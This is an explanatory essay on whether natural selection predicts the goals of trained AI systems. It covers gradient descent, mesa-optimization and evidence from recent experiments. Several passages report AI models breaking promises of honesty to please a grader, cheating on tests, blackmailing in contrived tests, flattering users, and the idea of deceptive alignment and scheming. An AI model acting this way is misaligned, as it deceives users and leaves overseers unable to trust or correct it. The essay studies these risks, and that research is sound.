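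Sotala has support in the scholarly literature. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness". In the population genetics of cooperators and defectors, selection drove average fitness down, which also supports Sotala.

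On this view, it is unsurprising that people don't pursue fitness. Selection favoured ancestors who looked after their children and were sometimes jealous of their mates, and people still behave this way. Sotala suggests that this is weak evidence for optimism about AI, because people have largely kept the motives that selection gave them even as their abilities grew.

A breeder who wants a certain colour can keep choosing it whatever happens, but birds that eat moths have no such plan, and dark moths spread only while they left more offspring than light ones. Leaving more copies is common to every case of natural selection. That doesn't make it anyone's goal, but it is a reasonable standard to compare with what people want.

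Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered a similar objection a year earlier. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, posted under the name So8res (2022), he agrees that evolution can't want anything. This doesn't reassure him, because people wouldn't obey evolution even if it could tell them what it wanted. An AI might likewise disregard our wishes, and might also object that they aren't very consistent.

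One of Sotala's readers was willing to drop the claim that fitness is the objective, and argued only that desires can stay the same while their effects change. An urge to blink largely determines what you do, but curiosity and the fear of death leave the method open, so new knowledge can lead to unprecedented behaviour. For most of history people could do little about smallpox, and then they eradicated it. Sotala replied that the ancients hated disease too and would have welcomed its eradication. He is right that the motive is old, but the reader's point was about actions, and the new effects of an old motive may not match the effects that led selection to favour it.

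### Contraception and eight billion people

Sotala also doubts that contraception is a good example. Sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, since human infants need years of care, and some hunter-gatherers have limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. He thinks selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that it still works much as it did. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. The other 78% had children, wanted them, or may have been undecided.

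A critic replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because it comes after a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. The critic also pointed to sperm banks, through which some men have fathered hundreds of children. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete to donate, but most never consider it and the banks have to pay donors. The opportunity is smaller than it sounds, since one reader estimated that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, and customers pass over many of those. Even so, the small number of applicants is odd. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection couldn't have favoured donating. This is a good explanation, and Yudkowsky, Tooby and Cosmides would give the same one.

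In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that human intelligence has been a great success when measured by reproductive fitness. ("Alignment" here means getting a mind to serve the aims of whatever made it.) The human population has grown from perhaps a few million before farming to more than eight billion. Cannell says that if intelligence usually led species to act against the spread of their genes, we would expect to find traces of the failures, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether each individual maximizes fitness, because selection works through large numbers of imperfect individuals.

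The size of the species is a doubtful measure, though. A gene variant spreads by outcompeting its rivals, and one that everybody carries gains no advantage over them when the population doubles. The missing ruins are weak evidence too, because as far as we know no other species has built a city, and if early humans had destroyed themselves, nobody would be here to record it. Cannell has shown that intelligence hasn't yet been a disaster for human genes, but it doesn't follow that people are trying to spread them.

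Soares separates the two questions with thought experiments. One is whether most parents would stop loving their children if the children could move into computers and leave their DNA behind. In another, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job for your genes more efficiently. A fitness-maximizer would accept, but Soares expects you wouldn't. These cases are far-fetched, so they can't show how much the difference matters in ordinary life.

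Birth rates fit a desire for some children, which competes with other desires, much better than a desire for as many descendants as possible. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having 2.25 children each on average, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable, and South Korea was at 0.75. The human population grew so large mainly because far more children survived, and people generally had fewer children as they became richer and gained more control over pregnancy. Birth rates are an imperfect measure of what people want, however, because many people have fewer children than they would like.

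Having few children could in principle leave a person with more descendants in the long run, if those children went on to have more children of their own. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. People from smaller families tended to get more education and higher incomes, but they didn't have more descendants. So at least in modern Sweden, parents who had few children raised their families' status but reduced their own fitness.

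Selection now favours people who want large families, so far as that wish is heritable, but it has had very little time to change what people want. By Yudkowsky's formula, a new variant that gave its carriers 10% more surviving children would need about 456 generations, or some 11,000 years, to spread through eight billion people. Variants that are already common could change people's wishes sooner, but the contraceptive pill has been on sale for less than three generations.

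## Whether training a neural network resembles natural selection

Selection left people with desires that are only stand-ins for fitness. Whether training will do something similar to AI depends on how training works, which Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 didn't discuss. But in 2006 he had already warned that AI might come about as humans did, through an accumulation of parts that happen to work, without anyone designing it in detail. He mainly worried that researchers might expect such a program to be friendly without any detailed idea of what would make it so, just as early AI researchers had expected without good reason that their programs would be intelligent. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly if you know that you don't know.

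Today's researchers don't deeply understand their systems either. A training procedure sets billions of numbers inside a neural network, and researchers are still trying to work out what those numbers do. It is less clear whether we can also predict from the likeness to evolution what such a system will pursue.

### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts them in a loop. The training program gives the network an example and measures the error in its output. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

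new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and outputs w times the input. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring w closer to 3.

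In a single backward pass through a network, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how the error would change with each of billions of weights. Natural selection makes no such calculation. For it to improve a weight, some offspring would have to be born with a different value by chance, and the better values would spread only as their carriers left more offspring.

Developers of language models use gradient descent in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the error is large when it gave the actual next word a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model, called the grader, scores them. Gradient descent then makes the better answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, set out one common version, which compares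 each answer with others to the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with correct answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

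### Genes compared with weights

In a 2022 post on LessWrong, Oliver Sourbut set out conditions under which natural selection and a common form of gradient descent are mathematically equivalent. Roughly, if mutations are small, a population that keeps its better mutants moves, on average, up the fitness gradient. Critics replied that this result relies on very simplified models of evolution. Two processes can also move in the same direction while adjusting quite different things.

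Natural selection changes genes, which only influence how a brain develops, while gradient descent directly changes a neural network's connections. The human genome stores at most about 750 megabytes, and nothing a person learns during life gets written into it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) regard this difference as critical, because a process that works only through genes has coarse control over motives. They run Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, and wrote the essay in reply to critics who told them their work would destroy the world.

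Training also gets much more feedback than natural selection does. An animal's life gives selection one result, the number of offspring it leaves, and that result applies to all its genes together. In pretraining, the network gets a correction for every word. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) presents a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, in which the optimist attributes odd human desires to the lack of feedback. Many different sets of drives can lead an animal to spread its genes, so which set evolves depends on the accidents of the ancestral environment. Billions of examples of the right output constrain what a network learns much more tightly.

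This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a single score may cover a very long answer. Any habit that happened to accompany right answers shares the credit for them, much as an animal's genes share the credit for its success. Reinforcement learning also resembles selection because it works only with existing variants. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that can open a chest with a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer when the key fails. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the model's training text, 9 of 10 runs learned to use it. When the switch was too rare, training kept rewarding the key and reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. A useful mutation can similarly disappear before it spreads. But developers can add more examples of the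 switch to the training text, whereas a species has to wait for the mutation.

Developers also choose what to reward, and they can stop partway, test the model and change the rules. They can even allow for how training will generalise, which natural selection cannot do. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, analyse a trainer who can correct an agent in only some situations and hopes that its preferences will shift in the others too. They find that the trainer should usually over-correct. For instance, someone training an overcautious assistant might demand slightly more boldness during training than they want, so that its behaviour elsewhere is about right. A more pessimistic trainer may do better to under-correct, or not to train at all.

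Inheritance also works differently. A child starts without its parents' knowledge, but copying a network's weights copies everything it has learned. Even a model that starts from fresh weights can inherit acquired habits, because developers often train it on answers that an older "teacher" model wrote. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through this kind of training but no reinforcement learning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

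Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but dropping the questions did not. The researchers don't know which features of the remaining answers transmit the traits. So a developer may pass on a fault without being able to find it in the training data, as a breeder can pass on a harmful gene that no test has identified.

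### From the selector to the organism

Most of Yudkowsky's early comparisons treated AI as another optimizer alongside natural selection. As developers turned from writing programs to training networks, writers on AI risk increasingly compared training to natural selection and the AI to an organism it had produced. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published in 2019, introduced the standard terms for this comparison. The training procedure is the "base optimizer". If the network it produces also searches for ways to reach some objective, the network is a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the base optimizer's. The paper's main real example was evolution as the base optimizer and humans as the mesa-optimizers.

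"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) separated two problems that earlier writers on hand-designed AI had less reason to distinguish. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which is a failure of "outer alignment", or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else, which is a failure of "inner alignment". The paper also described a system that understands it is in training and behaves well only so that its developers won't change its goals. Human evolution has no equivalent of this "deceptive alignment", because our ancestors didn't know that selection was acting on them.

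The paper presented these failures as possibilities to investigate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and that it will be just as hard to predict a trained AI's preferences once it is powerful. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they called a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

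Unpredictability alone doesn't support this conclusion, because if we can't predict what an AI will want, we can't be confident that it will want something harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that only a tiny share of possible goals lead to good outcomes. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue argues that if it takes 100 bits to specify a future that people could survive, making today's models somewhat more humanlike may supply only a few of those bits. The optimist replies that the share of goals with good outcomes may be much larger, so that a good approximation to human values would be nearly as good as an exact copy. Human evolution is one case of a mismatch, and we can't infer from it how large that share is.

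### Evolution as the builder of a learner

Pope, who attributed the sudden jump in human abilities to culture, also rejects evolution as evidence about an AI's goals. Genes build a brain that can learn, with a reward system that responds to sugar and fat, but a person comes to love ice cream by eating it rather than by inheriting that preference. In AI, the closest thing to selection would be a process that chose a learner's design and reward signal, while gradient descent is closer to the learning a person does.

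Pope adds that the usual story compares different learners. Our ancestors grew up without ice cream and modern people grow up with it, so the two groups have had different training. Developers fear a different case, in which a single trained model changes its behaviour in new surroundings after its release. If a developer rewarded an AI for eating ice cream and it came to like ice cream, nobody would call that a surprising failure.

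One reply is that the comparison with human learning is fair but not very reassuring. An engineer who designed the human reward system 100,000 years ago so that people would reproduce successfully would have made injuries hurt and sugar taste good, and given people an urge to explore. She would have known the purpose of every part, but she would still have been surprised by tattoos, astrology, people exploring video-game worlds from the sofa, and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. AI developers might likewise know exactly what they reward but fail to foresee how a capable learner will respond.

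The reply shows that learning inside a brain can also have strange results, but natural selection is then no longer the main evidence. The reply also depends on the engineer leaving the system unsupervised. Developers can watch what a model learns and correct it, at least until it can resist correction or hide what it is doing.

Barnett and colleagues think a model's values look fairly predictable when training is compared to human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. But a child can also learn to look obedient and drop the rules after leaving home, and the parents may not know beforehand whether the child accepts the rules. Since upbringing can lead to either outcome, the comparison can't show which one a given training method will produce.

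### Dogs and tigers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better model of training than natural selection because developers deliberately shape what they train. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thought it would plausibly fail only at levels of ability far beyond those of current humans.

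Dogs are again the encouraging example, because they have turned out rather well when judged by what their breeders wanted rather than by how many copies of their genes they try to leave. The optimist in Davis's dialogue expects that if we bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, they would remain roughly loyal as they became smarter than us. Training also has advantages over breeding. Breeders depend on existing variation, so nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English, while developers can start from random weights and specify billions of outputs.

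The pessimist answers with the flour beetles and the hens, which met a breeder's target in ways the breeder didn't want. Tigers illustrate a subtler problem. Deer and antelope can hardly tell orange from green, so tigers evolved a coat that hides them from their prey but looks bright orange to us. Selection favored coats that prey couldn't easily see, regardless of how they looked to other animals. Developers might similarly train a model that behaves well on every test they have but is dangerous in a way the tests can't detect. Dog breeders have the advantage of starting with a familiar animal, yet breeding for flat faces has left pugs struggling to breathe.

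The tiger is a good warning about blind spots, but it doesn't show that a model that passes its tests could work in almost any way inside. As Davis's optimist points out, researchers believe that networks are strongly biased towards simple solutions, which would explain why they work on examples that weren't in their training data. Researchers trained one network on sums in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When they examined its workings, they found a general method for doing such sums.

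The pessimist agrees about arithmetic but denies that the same reasoning applies to friendliness. Both sides accept that training data shapes behaviour. They disagree about whether the simplest solution, when the data consists of human judgements of good conduct, is to be good or to do whatever gets a good rating, and comparisons with other animals cannot settle this.

### The demand for evidence

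Barnett and colleagues object more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares should support their claim about present training methods with evidence from the models these methods produce. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues also think developers have made language models much more controllable since GPT-1 simply by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

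In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered their users. They take this behaviour as a sign of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, as one would expect of systems that learned from human writing. Barnett and colleagues are right that the list is poor evidence of alien drives, although humanlike drives can also be dangerous.

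Imitation of human characters may also explain less of a model's behaviour as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* concludes that strong reinforcement learning can favour whatever strategies earn reward, whether or not any human-like character would use them. Under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. This counts against the idea, which the post considers, that such training merely picks out one of the many human characters a model can imitate, because the reasoning should then go on sounding human.

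Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendliness, since developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss any evidence this way. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies through millions of corrections. A trained model would act friendly whether it cared about people or about its score. But Barnett and colleagues' complaint still has force, because a theory that fits every friendly act equally well is not yet testable. A useful experiment would have to create a situation in which the two motives lead to different behaviour.

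### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed such an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two. Any difference in the copies' behaviour must then come mainly from their beliefs about who wants what. They avoid the simpler method of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

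Researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

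Højmark and colleagues also used pointless preferences, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop in a program. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the model's choices changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more easily swayed by documents.

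They found a larger effect in another model, gpt-oss-120b, after training taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat.

These results come from few models, and the upward trend in o3 was stronger on some tasks than others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. We can't tell from one positive and one negative result how often it does, or whether the difference comes from the length of training, the tasks or the model.

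The o3 result fits the argument from evolution in that the developers wanted honest work and got a model that would give up honesty for a high score. But a model that had turned out as humans did would care about many things that used to go along with reward and hardly at all about reward itself, whereas the late version of o3 had moved closer to pursuing reward. In Yudkowsky's account, humans didn't evolve to pursue fitness because nobody had the concept and early brains couldn't plan far enough ahead. Neither obstacle applies to a language model that has read about graders and can reason about what they reward.

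Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* borrows a term from biology to describe AIs that pursue whatever leads training to favour them. It compares them with "schemers", which behave well in training only to serve a long-term goal of their own. A schemer has to keep checking whether good behaviour is still the best way to reach its goal. If training never requires that extra reasoning, the AI might lose it and become a plain fitness-seeker. This is a theoretical reason to think that reward-seeking is likelier than scheming.

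### Why a trait spreads during training

To explain the o3 result, one has to explain why training would favour thinking about the grader over learning to do each task. *Physics of RL* suggests that the cause is variety in the training tasks. If training consists of 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards may earn reward on all 100. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If real training works this way, developers face a trade-off. They usually add variety so that a model will learn the intended behaviour instead of a shortcut, but variety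 may also favour reward-seeking, which is the most general shortcut.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the "training pressures" that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. Most explanations of why traits spread have been qualitative, and measurements would give researchers a common way to test these explanations.

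Soubki and colleagues connect training to population genetics directly, by deriving Price's equation for reinforcement learning. They treat every possible pair of question and answer as a member of a population, with its probability in place of its numbers. An update multiplies each probability by some factor, which corresponds to relative fitness. The average level of any trait in the answers then changes by

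covariance (factor, trait)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of these answers 10% more probable. The covariance is 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises to 22%. As in biology, the full equation has another term for changes in the trait itself. That term is zero for a trait of the text, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

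The equation doesn't show that training is a kind of natural selection. It follows from the definitions and would hold for any change in the probabilities, including one made by hand. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting that can't forecast a training run. It is useful for showing how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. In a small simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers each, they gave some answers a trait that had no influence on the score. The trait became more common when good answers tended to have it, and rarer when bad answers did. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and compare it to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

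They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers. The covariances accounted for the overall change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

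Soubki and colleagues present this as hitchhiking too, but it is more like the taste for sugar. A model that couldn't do the sum would be right a quarter of the time if it guessed among the four options, and half the time if it followed the hint. The habit itself therefore increased the model's reward in training, and it became a fault when the hints were wrong. The experiment suggests that the developers could have remedied this by making the hints less reliable, which was not possible in natural selection. Soubki and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, which requires knowing about the trait and being able to measure it.

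### Where training has worked as intended

Other experiments suggest that training can instil what developers want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, and improved it using results from public safety tests.

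The best methods greatly reduced the faults and left the models' general abilities largely intact. The improvement carried over to a safety test the agents hadn't used, to long conversations in which an auditor probed the model, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop them.

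Selection on an imperfect measure of good behaviour can therefore improve the behaviour as well as the score. But researchers already understood these faults and could test for them, and breeders also do best under those conditions. The gains on new tests are weaker evidence about the models' motives than about their behaviour, because a reward-seeking model could recognise those tests and do well on them. Running Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the models before and after the repairs would help show whether the agents had changed what the models were pursuing.

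Less encouraging evidence comes from simpler agents, whose aims are easier to work out. In 2022, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ran to the right anyway. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have begun to study such failures systematically. They trained agents in more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features were one influence on the goals the agents carried over. If results like theirs hold for larger systems, developers could use a model's training history to predict where it is likely to go wrong, and change the training.
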